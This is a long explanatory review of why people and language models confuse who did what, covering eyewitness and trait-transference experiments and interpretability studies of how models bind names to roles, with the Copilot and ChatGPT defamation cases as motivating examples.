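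Knowing somebody well does not prevent the error either. A family friend who knew Dewey and Gerald Davis by name, and knew how they had met, accused them of abduction and sexual assault, and both men were wrongly convicted. In *False Memories of Familiar Faces*, Cash, Papesh and Harrison (2025) cite this case as an example of unconscious transference to people the witness could name, and offer one of their experiments as a laboratory parallel.

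In one experiment, 100 students saw faces against pictures of places such as a beach or a jail. Half the faces belonged to American celebrities whom the students could name, and half to European actors whom hardly any of them knew. Some faces appeared three times in one place, some in three different places, and some only once. In the test, students saw a new photograph of each person and judged whether that person had appeared in the place shown.

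When a face had appeared in three different places, students wrongly accepted a fourth place for 28% of the celebrities and 16% of the unknown actors. For faces they had seen once, the figures were 15% and 8%. For faces that had always appeared in the same place, they were 17% and 13%, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the wrong places had appeared with anyone else, so students could not have been mixing up two people. Cash and colleagues conclude that the students had only a weak link between the face and its place, and relied on how familiar the face was.

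However, the students were better overall at judging the celebrities, because they also accepted far more of the correct places (for faces seen in three places, 63% for celebrities against 34% for the others). Fame thus mainly lowered the amount of evidence they required before saying "yes", rather than damaging their memory. The experiment also tested memory for places, not actions, so it bears more directly on "where do I know this person from?" than on "what did this person do?"

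A witness can also get the wrong culprit from someone else. In Thorley's own experiment, 168 people watched a video in which a woman with short dark hair bought a stolen camera in a pub. Another woman, with long light brown hair, sat at the same table. The participants then read a statement by a supposed fellow witness. A week later, they were asked who had bought the camera.

When the statement named nobody, 7% of participants blamed the innocent woman. When a 21-year-old witness accused her, 43% blamed her and 36% still blamed the buyer. When an 82-year-old witness made the same accusation, only 7% blamed her. Participants rated the older witness as less competent, credible and accurate, although the two witnesses' statements were almost identical. Each group had only 28 people, but a difference of twelve people against two would be unlikely to arise by chance.

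Thorley thinks that most of the people who blamed the innocent woman had become unsure and trusted the statement, but cannot rule out that some came to remember her buying the camera. The distinction matters because a person who defers to a statement still has a memory to go back to. Either way, the innocent woman's presence in the video did not by itself lead people to blame her very often.

### Innocent people in the news

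News reports often show innocent people alongside guilty ones. Ruby Clark, a Detroit resident, sued ABC News over a report on prostitution in her neighbourhood. The film showed her walking down the street immediately after the narrator mentioned prostitutes. The soundtrack identified her as a resident, but an appeals court agreed that viewers could have taken her for a prostitute.

Grimes and Drechsel (1996), in *Word-Picture Juxtaposition, Schemata, and Defamation in Television News*, made a fictional report that followed the same pattern and inserted it into a realistic newscast. The narrator clearly identified one woman as a prostitute, and spoke of residents' frustration while another woman walked down a street. In one version the prostitute was black and the resident was white, and in the other their races were reversed. The viewers were 100 white students.

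On multiple-choice questions about the women's race, viewers who saw a black prostitute made almost no errors, while those who saw a black resident averaged 34% correct. The two versions otherwise had the same film and script, so these alone cannot explain the errors. Viewers seem to have assigned the two roles according to a racial stereotype.

A second story, about a surgeon facing a malpractice suit and a colleague who criticised the surgeon, gave weaker results. Grimes and Drechsel expected viewers to misremember a female surgeon as a man and so blame her male colleague. The difference on the multiple-choice questions was too small to be reliable. When viewers described the people in their own words, female viewers did better with the female surgeon than with the male one, which was the opposite of the prediction.

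Some viewers in the study gave their descriptions immediately and others three days later. Among those who saw versions that went against the stereotypes, accuracy was 69% immediately and 42% after three days. Among those who saw versions that fit the stereotypes, it was 42% immediately and 82% after three days. Memory of a news item does not improve that much over three days, so the later group was probably reconstructing the roles from expectation, which happened to be right for that version.

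These groups had 18 to 28 people each, and the questions were about race and gender, not directly about whether the resident was a prostitute. A viewer who remembers a black prostitute and a white resident has swapped the two women's races. This is close to a role reversal, but it might not lead the viewer to accuse Clark if they met her.

### Speakers who take on the traits they describe

The closest human parallel to a language model mistaking a reporter for the criminal they covered is an error people make about whoever tells a story. If Mary says that her friend John returned a lost wallet with the money still in it, listeners tend to think of John as honest, often without intending to judge him. Psychologists call this spontaneous trait inference. Listeners also come to see Mary as a little more honest, although she only described what John did. This is called spontaneous trait transference.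 It happens with bad traits too, so a person who describes a friend's cruelty can seem crueller.

Four studies published in 1998 established the effect. They found that the association between speaker and trait lasted and influenced what people later thought of the speaker. The association appeared even when the listener had no logical reason to infer anything.

The most likely reason is that listeners link whatever they are looking at to whatever they are thinking about. The wallet story makes them think of honesty while they are looking at Mary's face, and they store the two together in memory. In an experiment, Brown and Bassili replaced the faces with photographs of objects. Participants came to associate even a banana with the trait in the sentence beside it, though they can't have thought the banana had done what the sentence described.

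This makes transference different from a role reversal. Copilot's answers attributed other people's crimes to Bernklau, whereas a listener who thinks slightly worse of a speaker need not believe that the speaker did anything. Crawford, Skowronski and colleagues (2007), in *Interfering with inferential, but not associative, processes underlying spontaneous trait inference*, tested whether transference happens because listeners mistake the speaker for the person in the story. They asked participants to consider whether each speaker was lying. This weakened the impressions participants formed of speakers who described their own behaviour, but not of speakers who described somebody else's. If participants had confused the two kinds of speaker, the task should have weakened both effects. Crawford and colleagues conclude that mistaken identity does not cause transference.

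They also conclude that people infer a trait in someone who describes their own behaviour, but only associate the trait with someone who describes another person's. In *A Connectionist Model of Spontaneous Trait Inference and Spontaneous Trait Transference*, Orghian, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2015) use a simple network model to argue that association alone can account for both effects. Reproducing the data with this model shows that one process could be enough, but doesn't show that people use only one. A single process would also have to produce much stronger links in some conditions than in others, because when Goren and Todorov separated the photograph from the description of the behaviour, transference disappeared while inference about the person who had acted remained.

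Ramos, Garcia-Marques and Hamilton (2018), in *Spontaneous trait inference and transference*, removed the faces and gave only names, the change that matters most for a comparison with written text. Their 52 students read twelve sentences, each for five seconds. In half of the sentences the named person did something, as when Christopher Allen visited a sick friend in hospital, and in the rest the named person described a friend, as when Paul Campbell said that his friend Isaac could speak three languages.

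After four minutes of anagrams, the students saw each name with a trait word, such as "friendly", and decided whether that exact word had been in the sentence with the name. The critical sentences never contained the trait word. But a student who had linked Christopher Allen to friendliness while reading should be more likely to say "yes" by mistake to "friendly" than to a trait implied by a different sentence.

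Students wrongly accepted 52% of the matching traits and 35% of the mismatched ones for people who had acted, compared with 37% and 45% for people who had only described a friend. Transference would produce the opposite of the second difference, which could easily be due to chance. Half the students were told to form an impression of the people, but this made no difference to either result.

Ramos and colleagues explain this by what links each person to the trait. Christopher Allen matters to his sentence, with or without a picture, because he is the one who visits the friend. Paul Campbell matters much less to a sentence about Isaac's languages, so without a picture of his face to draw attention to him, little links him to the trait.

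The sample is small for a conclusion that rests on finding no effect. Each student judged only two matching and two mismatched traits for the speakers, so the study could have missed a weak transfer. The effect for people who had acted was only just statistically significant. The direct comparison between the two patterns is better evidence, because they differed by more than chance would readily produce. However, all the students saw names, so the claim that faces make the difference depends on comparing them with participants in earlier studies. The sentences about friends also named the friend, so students could have linked the trait to the friend instead of the speaker.

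A newspaper byline gives a reporter's name but doesn't show their face, and it usually appears above a story that names many other people. If Ramos and colleagues are right, people who read Bernklau's trial reports would be unlikely to think worse of him for them, though they might if they watched him describe the same crimes on television.

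## How models work out who did what in a sentence

Before anyone can remember who accused whom, they have to work it out from a sentence. Two different sentences can report the same accusation:

- The auditor accused the mayor.
- The mayor was accused by the auditor.

In both sentences, the auditor is the agent, the person who acts, and the mayor is the patient, the person acted on. These roles describe the event, while subject and object are positions in the sentence. The mayor is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second, but the patient in both.

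Readers can use word order, since the first person named in an English sentence is usually the agent. Grammar is more reliable. In "The auditor was accused by the mayor", "was" and "by" mark the sentence as passive, so the auditor is the patient. Readers also use what they know about the world, such as that auditors accuse mayors more often than mayors accuse auditors. In this sentence, word order and expectation both suggest that the auditor made the accusation, and only "was" and "by" rule it out. A reader who misses those two words will reverse the roles even though the text states them correctly.

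### What the vector for a sentence contains

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined BERT (2018), GPT-2 small (2019) and two larger models from 2023, Llama 2 and Persimmon. All four had been trained only to predict words, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

The researchers compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that kept the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that swapped them ("The author saved the lawyer"). For each sentence, they took the vector at the full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole text. They then measured the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is how closely they point in the same direction.

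In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the one with exchanged roles than to the passive with the same meaning. Denning and colleagues estimate that this would hold for 77–91% of such sentences in Llama 2 and 95–100% in BERT. But when 117 people rated the same kinds of pairs, they judged the passive to be more similar to the original than the sentence with exchanged roles was. They rated the passive about as similar to the original as a version made of near-synonyms ("The attorney rescued the writer").

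The comparison is not quite even, because the people judged meaning, whereas the researchers measured the models' internal activity. The exchanged sentence also contains the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by", so vocabulary may account for part of the models' result.

A second experiment looked for role information anywhere in the vector. It used 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve grammatical forms, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". A probe had to decide whether two sentences assigned the same roles or swapped them. The researchers trained it on ten forms and tested it on the other two, so a shortcut such as looking for the word "by" wouldn't work.

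Guessing would give 50%, and most probes scored below 60%. The best probe, on GPT-2's fifth layer, averaged about 63%, but its score ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the forms it had to handle. For comparison, about 70% of people rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with exchanged roles.

Attention heads gave much better results. A probe that used only the attention weights of one head in BERT reached 79%, and did about equally well whether the two sentences were grammatically alike or very different. In most of the sentence forms, this head drew more information from the agent than from the patient when it updated the verb. The researchers could test only BERT this way, because the method requires a model that uses both earlier and later words to represent each word.

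### How information can be present but weak

A simplified calculation shows how a vector can contain the roles even though its overall similarity to other vectors hardly reflects them. Suppose a sentence's vector is the sum of three parts at right angles to each other: *w* for its words, *g* for its grammatical form and *r* for its roles. Suppose also that making the sentence passive reverses *g*, and exchanging the roles reverses *r*:

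- original: *w* + *g* + *r*
- roles exchanged: *w* + *g* − *r*
- passive: *w* − *g* + *r*

If the squared lengths of the parts are 80, 15 and 5, the original sentence has a similarity of (80 + 15 − 5)/100 = 0.90 to the exchanged sentence and (80 − 15 + 5)/100 = 0.70 to the passive. A probe that measured only the direction of *r* would still identify the roles every time.

This could explain the first experiment but not the second, because a probe should find even a small *r* if it always points the same way. Perhaps *r* points in different directions for different grammatical forms. Or the model may store most of the role information elsewhere, such as in the vectors of the names. When a model answers a question, its attention heads can read those vectors directly, so the full stop's vector doesn't have to contain all the role information.

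Newer models give clearer results, though on easier sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, could accurately read the subject, verb and object from the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They approximate the vector for "The linguist will see the student" as a sum of bindings, which in simplified form is

*h* ≈ *linguist* ⊗ *subject* + *see* ⊗ *verb* + *student* ⊗ *object*.

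Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, so each pairing of a word and a position gets its own pattern. Swapping the linguist and the student therefore changes the total. If the model only added up the words' vectors, the total would be the same in either order.

All these sentences were active, so the subject was always the agent and the probes could not distinguish subjects from agents. Zhang and McCoy also ran a patching experiment that comes closer to testing roles. After "The linguist will see the student", the model had to complete "The student will be seen by the". Copying activations from this text into a text about an actor shifted the answer from the actor towards the linguist. But since the second sentence already mentions the student, the model could also get the right answer by naming the other person.

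Models seem to learn something about roles from word prediction alone, but further training makes that knowledge much more useful. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), Griffiths and Musolesi trained four very small models on Wikipedia articles, then tested them on questions such as "Who took a walk?". With the main network fixed after this training, the models scored 36–45 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, against 24–26 for networks with random weights. Retraining the whole network on the questions raised the scores to 45–66. Some questions were about times and places, so the scores do not measure only how well the models identified agents and patients.

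### Surprise at the wrong verb

Role information affects a model's answer only if it changes the probabilities the model assigns to words. Psychologists use a similar test for people, based on the N400, a brain response that electrodes on the scalp detect about 400 milliseconds after a reader sees a word. The N400 is usually larger when the word is unexpected.

In 2016 Chow and colleagues had people read sentences such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" and versions with the two people swapped ("which waitress the customer had served"). The N400 to "served" was about the same in both, although customers don't usually serve waitresses. People do use the roles when they have time to think. Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) reports that people completing such sentences were on average 23 percentage points more likely to supply a given verb when the roles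 suited it.

*A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022) explains this by dividing a reader's surprise into two parts. The reader first settles on a likely interpretation (for example, that the waitress served the customer). The N400 reflects how surprising the verb is under that interpretation, and the P600, a later brain response, reflects the discrepancy between the interpretation and the actual sentence.

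The N400 does depend on roles in some experiments. *The Relation between Thematic Role Computing and Semantic Relatedness Processing* found that it was about 0.6 microvolts larger at the verb in a patient condition than in an agent condition. *Broadening the Agent Preference Hypothesis Through Experiencers* describes a German experiment in which the last word determined the roles. "Dass Bertram Surferinnen gratuliert hat" means that Bertram congratulated surfers, but ending it with "haben" instead makes it mean that the surfers congratulated Bertram. Readers showed an N400 when Bertram turned out to be the patient, presumably because they had assumed that the first person mentioned was the agent.

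Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, gave sentences from the human experiments to seven models and measured surprisal. The surprisal of a word *w* after a context *c* is

*S*(*w*, *c*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | *c*),

where *P* is the probability the model gives the word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. For each pair of sentences, the researchers calculated

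effect = *S*(verb, implausible context) − *S*(verb, plausible context).

An effect near zero means that the model found the verb equally likely in both.

| Change | Example | Early human response | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged roles | which customer the waitress **served** / which waitress the customer **served** | Little difference | Small; none in GPT-2 small |
| Replaced participant | which illustrator the author had **hired** / which readers the author had **hired** | Clear difference | Larger |
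| Changed verb | The hearty meal was **devoured** / was **devouring** | Little difference | Largest in every model |

Like people, the models reacted more to a replaced participant than to exchanged roles. But every model also reacted strongly when a changed verb turned a patient into an agent, as in "The hearty meal was devouring." People largely miss this change in their early response, as they do exchanged roles. Lee and colleagues conclude that people handle both kinds of role change in the same way and the models don't.

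Changing the verb does not test roles alone, however, because the models had to compare two different words, "devoured" and "devouring", and could react to the ending without working out who ate what. Probes on these sentences scored almost perfectly, probably because they too could rely on the ending.

The probe results for the exchanged sentences are more informative because these sentences keep the same verb. A probe that used the verb's vector to judge whether the verb fitted its context did little better than chance on GPT-2 small and reached about 70% on GPT-2 medium and BERT-large. On RoBERTa-large it reached about 90% in the middle layers, then fell to 70% towards the last layers, so some of the information may have become harder to read before the model produced its output.

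Lee and colleagues also looked at the attention head that linked the verb most strongly to its subject. In GPT-2 small, this head gave 53% of its attention to the subject and 18–19% to the object in the role-reversed sentences. They infer that the model identifies the roles correctly but uses them poorly when it predicts the verb. But in "which customer the waitress served", the subject comes right before the verb, so a head that simply attended to the nearest noun would give similar figures.

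GPT-2 small, the weakest model on exchanged roles, came closest to the early human response. But a model that was simply bad at using roles would give the same result, so the match doesn't mean that GPT-2 small processes sentences as people do. The result fits a wider pattern that *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes, in which larger models predict text better but human reading times worse.

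### Results from newer models

Results from 2018 and 2019 models are weak evidence of what current chatbots get wrong. In *ROLECUE*, Abtahi and Maksud (2026) tested eight newer open models that accept both images and text. In the text-only part of the test, the models read short sentences about a person in red and a person in blue, such as "Blue is pushed by red", and had to choose who was pushing. Neither person was more likely to be the agent, so only the grammar indicated the answer. The table gives the percentage correct when the patient came first, with 22 or 24 sentences per language.

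| Model | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7 | 87.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.4 | 59.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77.3 | 45.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100 | 100 |

Qwen3-VL-8B got only 4 of 24 English passives right (16.7%), well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that it mostly took the first person mentioned for the agent. MiniCPM's score is harder to interpret, because Abtahi and Maksud asked each question twice with the answer options reversed and counted this model's inconsistent answers as wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better in English when asked whether a sentence matched a picture, so it could use the passive in one task but not in the other.

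The largest models made no errors on the English passives, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generally scored highly across the whole test. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B got every English passive right and most of the equivalent German sentences wrong, so a model that does well in English may still confuse who did what in a German court report.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant asked people and 31 language models the same questions in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025). For example, one question about the sentence "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" was "Did the barber climb the mountain?" On sentences of this type, people answered correctly 37% of the time, while GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 were always right. The people saw one word at a time, for half a second each, could not go back, and had five seconds to answer.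 Late answers counted as wrong, which can bring accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

Models had more trouble with sentences that first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The deer is the one running, but it's easy to read it as the one being hunted too. Across four types of such sentences, GPT-5 scored 47% when it reasoned little before answering. More reasoning raised its score on the hunting type from 32% to 87%. The answer scored as correct for "Did the man hunt the deer?" is no, though a reasonable reader might well guess that he did.

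The choice of verb also affects comparisons between people and models. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) argue in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* that an earlier study overestimated people's performance and underestimated that of models. People and models both had particular trouble with actions that may be mutual, such as kissing. If Anna kissed Boris, he may well have kissed her too, so a question with the roles exchanged has no clear answer. Accusing and bribing don't have this problem.

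### Sentences that make little sense

The N400 reflects only the first half-second after a word appears, but people sometimes keep the wrong interpretation after that. Since the early 2000s, psychologists such as Fernanda Ferreira have argued that much reading is only "good enough". Readers often settle for a plausible meaning without fully working out the grammar, especially when a passive sentence describes an unlikely event.

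Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, used sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and asked whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. They mixed these sentences with other constructions and with plausible versions. In some trials, people also had to do simple addition with numbers that appeared between the words.

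People answered correctly for 95% of the plausible sentences and 92% of the implausible ones without the additions, and for 82% and 75% with them. The gap grew from about 3 to 6 percentage points, but only 14 people remained in the analysis, which the researchers considered too few for a statistical test. They had also excluded people who did badly on the implausible sentences to begin with, so the figures probably understate how often people misread such sentences.

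Seven models did the same tasks. GPT-4o made more errors on implausible sentences when it had to solve the addition problems than when it could ignore them, and it often failed on passives. Without its small grammatical words, the example sentence becomes "bartender blend cocktail", which describes an ordinary event. o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency but stayed close to 100% correct. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did worse even when they could ignore the addition problems, so the presence of the problems alone may have disrupted them. The captions and headlines that often interrupt reports on web pages might have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test that.

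### Is a misreading a memory error?

Suppose a woman misreads "The auditor was accused by the mayor" in an article and tells a colleague a week later that the auditor accused the mayor. She has correctly remembered what she understood. Thinking harder about where the memory came from won't correct the mistake unless it leads her to reread the article.

The source-monitoring framework mainly explains how people lose or misjudge links between features, not how "was" and "by" determine which link to form. So a pure misreading isn't a source-monitoring error, even under the framework's broad definition of a source.

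The boundary is less clear in people than this example suggests. Someone who reads one word at a time has to remember the banker and the barber until the end of the sentence, and psychologists attribute some errors on such sentences to interference between similar nouns. This interference resembles the confusion between similar sources in the voice experiment. A model has the whole sentence in its context and can use any earlier word, which may be why the strongest models do well on these sentences.

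Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by asking about the sentence while it's still in view and again several pages later. A wrong answer to the first question points to a problem in reading the sentence or using what it says, not to forgetting. If the first answer is right but the later one is wrong, the reader or model worked out who did what and then lost that information or failed to retrieve it. Delay should increase only the second kind of error, and instructions to think about the source should help only with that kind.

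Neither of the two best-known cases looks like a simple misreading. ChatGPT's answers about Hood very probably came from its weights, so the context contained no sentence to misread. The model could have handled such sentences badly during training, but tests on finished models can't show whether it did. In Bernklau's case, grammar within a sentence would not have been enough to identify his role, because a byline has no verb and makes him neither agent nor patient of a crime.

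## How models keep names tied to roles within a text

A model that has worked out from the grammar who accused whom still has to keep each name linked to its role until somebody asks. A story that states every role outright takes the grammar out of the problem:

- Anna is the accuser. Boris is the accused. Clara is the witness.

To answer "What is Boris's role?", a model needs the binding between "Boris" and "accused". It can't work out the answer from which words appeared, because all three names and all three roles are in the context, or from its training, because the story is invented. A model that lost the bindings would still have the familiar names and roles but not which went with which, much like a person who makes a conjunction error.

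### A shared tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model marks both halves of a pair with the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. For example, Anna and "accuser" get tag 0, Boris and "accused" get tag 1, and Clara and "witness" get tag 2. The residual stream then contains the name plus tag 1 at "Boris" and the role plus tag 1 at "accused". When a question mentions Boris, the model retrieves the role with the matching tag.

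They describe this with one function for entities (here, the names) and one for attributes (here, the roles):

*Γ*ₑ(*e*, *k*) = *f*ₑ(*e*) + *b*ₑ(*k*)

*Γ*ₐ(*a*, *k*) = *f*ₐ(*a*) + *b*ₐ(*k*)

The vectors *f* represent the name *e* and the role *a*, and the vectors *b* represent the tag of pair number *k*. The tag doesn't depend on the person or the role. So if the proposal is right, swapping two tags without changing the words should make the model answer incorrectly.

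Feng and Steinhardt tried this on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. Each text placed two people in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question was which city one of them lived in. They could not measure a tag by itself, so they estimated the difference between two tags. They subtracted the vector of the first country in one text from the vector of the second country in another, and averaged over 500 samples. The countries themselves cancelled out, which left

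*Δ*ₐ = *b*ₐ(1) − *b*ₐ(0).

Adding *Δ*ₐ to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags. The same method works for the names. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched the text.

| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries' tags exchanged | 0 | 3 |
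| Names' tags exchanged | 0 | 1 |
| Both exchanged | 97 | 99 |
| Random shifts of the same size | 97–98 | 100 |

Swapping the tags on one side almost always made the model answer that Alice was in Bangkok and Bob was in Paris. Swapping them on both sides restored the right answers, as expected if the model only checks whether two tags match. The random shifts rule out the possibility that any change of this size would disrupt the model's answers.

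This is a complete role reversal induced in the laboratory. The text stayed the same, but changing one small component of a few vectors made the model pair names with the wrong countries.

Feng and Steinhardt also varied the distance between two tags. The model reliably told the two people apart when the tags were far from each other, but its accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance with two people, when the tags were close together.

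The tags also worked across different kinds of text. In a version with three people, where guessing would give 33%, the researchers replaced the original tags with tags from other texts. Accuracy was 88% when the replacements came from other texts about capitals, 71% when they came from texts about coloured shapes and 47% when they came from short biographies. It is therefore reasonable to expect similar tags for accusers and witnesses, though none of these texts described one person doing something to another. In one question-answering task, however, the researchers found that the model bound the pair directly, without a shared tag.

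### The tag mostly records who came first

Tag 1 and tag 2 differ mainly by order of mention, according to Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*.

Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the vectors for the box names lay along a line in the order the text mentioned them. The researchers then moved the vector for Box Z along this line in equal steps. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. After three steps it still answered the map, and at the fourth it skipped an object. One would expect this if each place in the order covers a stretch of the line and the steps don't quite match those stretches. Across 1,000 texts, the most common answer after three steps was the object three places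 along.

They found the same pattern in texts about people who sell, move or bring things, and in other model families. In the accusation story, moving Boris one step along the line would change him from the accused to the witness.

This seems to contradict another of Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. They altered the part of the computation that encodes each token's position, so that the two names in effect swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. Both results can be true, because the model probably assigns the tag as it processes the text, according to which name comes first, and the tag then stays in the name's vector. Moving the vector afterwards moves the tag with it. Dai and colleagues also distinguish order from position, by adding filler words and repeated phrases that push a name further into the text without changing its place in the order.

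If the model slightly misreads Boris's order-based tag, it should give him the role of the person mentioned just before or after him, whatever that role is.

### Three ways to find the answer

When a text mentions three people, their order is usually enough for a model to match names to roles. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 entries and found that models combine three methods of retrieval.

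The *positional* mechanism uses the order of the statements. To answer "What is Boris's role?", the model finds Boris in the second statement and takes the role from that statement.

The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question. The model looks for a role that is bound to "Boris", wherever it appears.

The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. It matters most for questions such as "Who is the accused?", where the answer comes before the clue in the story. A model reads from left to right, so the vector at "Boris" can't contain the later word "accused", but the vector at "accused" can contain a pointer back to "Boris". The model can pick up this pointer and follow it to the name.

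In ordinary use all three lead to the same answer, so the researchers needed texts in which they would disagree. Their texts were about matters such as which box held which object or who played which instrument. With roles, the design looks like this:

- Original: Anna is the accuser, Boris the accused, Clara the witness and Daniel the judge. What is Daniel?
- Second text: Boris is the accuser, Anna the witness, Clara the accused and Daniel the judge. What is Anna?

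The researchers ran the model on the second text, copied the vector at the last token of the question, and patched it into the run on the original text. If the vector contains a position, it points to the second statement, and the answer becomes "accused". If it contains the name "Anna", the answer becomes "accuser", her role in the original. If it contains a pointer to the answer, the answer becomes "witness". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "judge".

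In lists of 20, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the copied position was at the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The rest were mostly close to the position the vector pointed to, and answers farther away were rarer. So a signal for the tenth person may instead select the ninth or eleventh.

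The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found it again with a different analysis, which sorted questions by whether patches between them had the effect the positional account predicts. In lists of ten, the account worked for the first three places and the last, but failed for the six in between.

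Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the combination in a formula for the score of each person *i* in the list:

score(*i*) = *w*₁ · *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*₂ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*₃ · [*i* = *r*]

The first term is a bell curve centred on position *p*, with a width *σ* that is largest near the middle of the list. The terms in square brackets are 1 for the person the lexical or reflexive mechanism selects and 0 for everyone else. The weights *w* determine how much each mechanism counts, and the second and third weights depend on the position in the list.

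For one Gemma model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving everyone in the list the same probability.

The 20% figure describes what happens when researchers deliberately make the mechanisms disagree, not the model's usual accuracy. On the task with boxes, the same Gemma model answered about 98% of ordinary questions correctly, and on Li and colleagues' lists of ten it exceeded 98%. When the mechanisms agree, the two precise ones compensate for the imprecise one.

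Errors should therefore appear when the lexical and reflexive mechanisms fail. In one test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in vectors that pointed to words absent from the text. The model then relied on position alone, and its answers were scattered around the correct position.

Long texts may have a similar effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the statements. Making the text ten times longer made little difference. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for its first member. They suggest that this could explain why models often fail to use information in the middle of long documents.

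In shorter texts, the number of people matters more than the number of words. Lists with fewer members gave nearly the same results when the researchers padded them to the length of a 20-member list. Positional errors should therefore be rare in a news story with three people. A search tool that collects extracts from several trials could easily put a dozen defendants, lawyers and reporters in the context, which is closer to the lists where position becomes unreliable.

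### Information about the previous person

A neighbour's role could interfere through the content of the model's vectors as well as through position, since those vectors may still contain Anna's role when the model reaches "Boris is the accused".

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for such leftovers in Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. The sentences implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty, without naming it. They then trained a probe on the residual stream at the full stops. The probe contained several classifiers, called slots, and learned which of them to use for each character at each point in the text, so it could find a trait even if the model represented the trait differently later on.

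The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. It did much worse on earlier characters, except for the first in the list, whose trait stayed readable far into the text. Averaged over all characters and places, accuracy was 30% with one slot and 47% with two, compared with about 7% for guessing. One slot specialised in the current character and the other in the previous one. The two slots' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model represents "this person is honest" and "the previous person was honest" in largely separate ways.

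A single vector can therefore contain the roles of two people. Role reversal may happen when the model reads the wrong slot and gives Boris Anna's role. Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses each slot, with 200 trials for each kind of question.

| Question | Does the current-person slot affect the answer? | Does the previous-person slot affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes | Yes |
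| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Unclear | Yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Yes | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character called? | Yes | No effect |

Researchers used one list in which Alice was tall and Carol was funny, and a second list with the traits swapped. Copying the activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences from one list to the other changed which name the model gave. Copying the activations at the sentences after theirs did not, although a probe could detect Alice's and Carol's traits in those activations.

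The researchers used steering for the question about opposite traits. Shifting the previous-person slot towards a conflicting trait made the model more likely to report a conflict, but only when they changed the input to the feed-forward layers. Steering the current-person slot in either direction made a "yes" more likely, probably because it just disrupted the model.

The obvious explanation therefore looks wrong, at least for this model and for simple questions. "What is the tall character called?" has the same form as "Who is the accused?", and the model answered it from the character's own sentence. The leftover role was present but did not affect the answer. It might affect answers to questions about how two people relate, such as whether one contradicted the other.

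### Two people who share one object

The same study found a kind of sentence that does cause errors:

- Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

A reader easily sees that Bob prepares drinks. A model has difficulty because "food" comes after both subjects and both verbs. At that one word, it has to record that Alice prepares food and Bob consumes it, without confusing their roles.

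Bogdan and Lindsey made 100 such texts and asked four questions about each, one for every combination of person and verb. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with a single word. Guessing between the two objects would give 50% accuracy.

Qwen3-32B did barely better than that. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently. Within each model family, the more capable model always did better.

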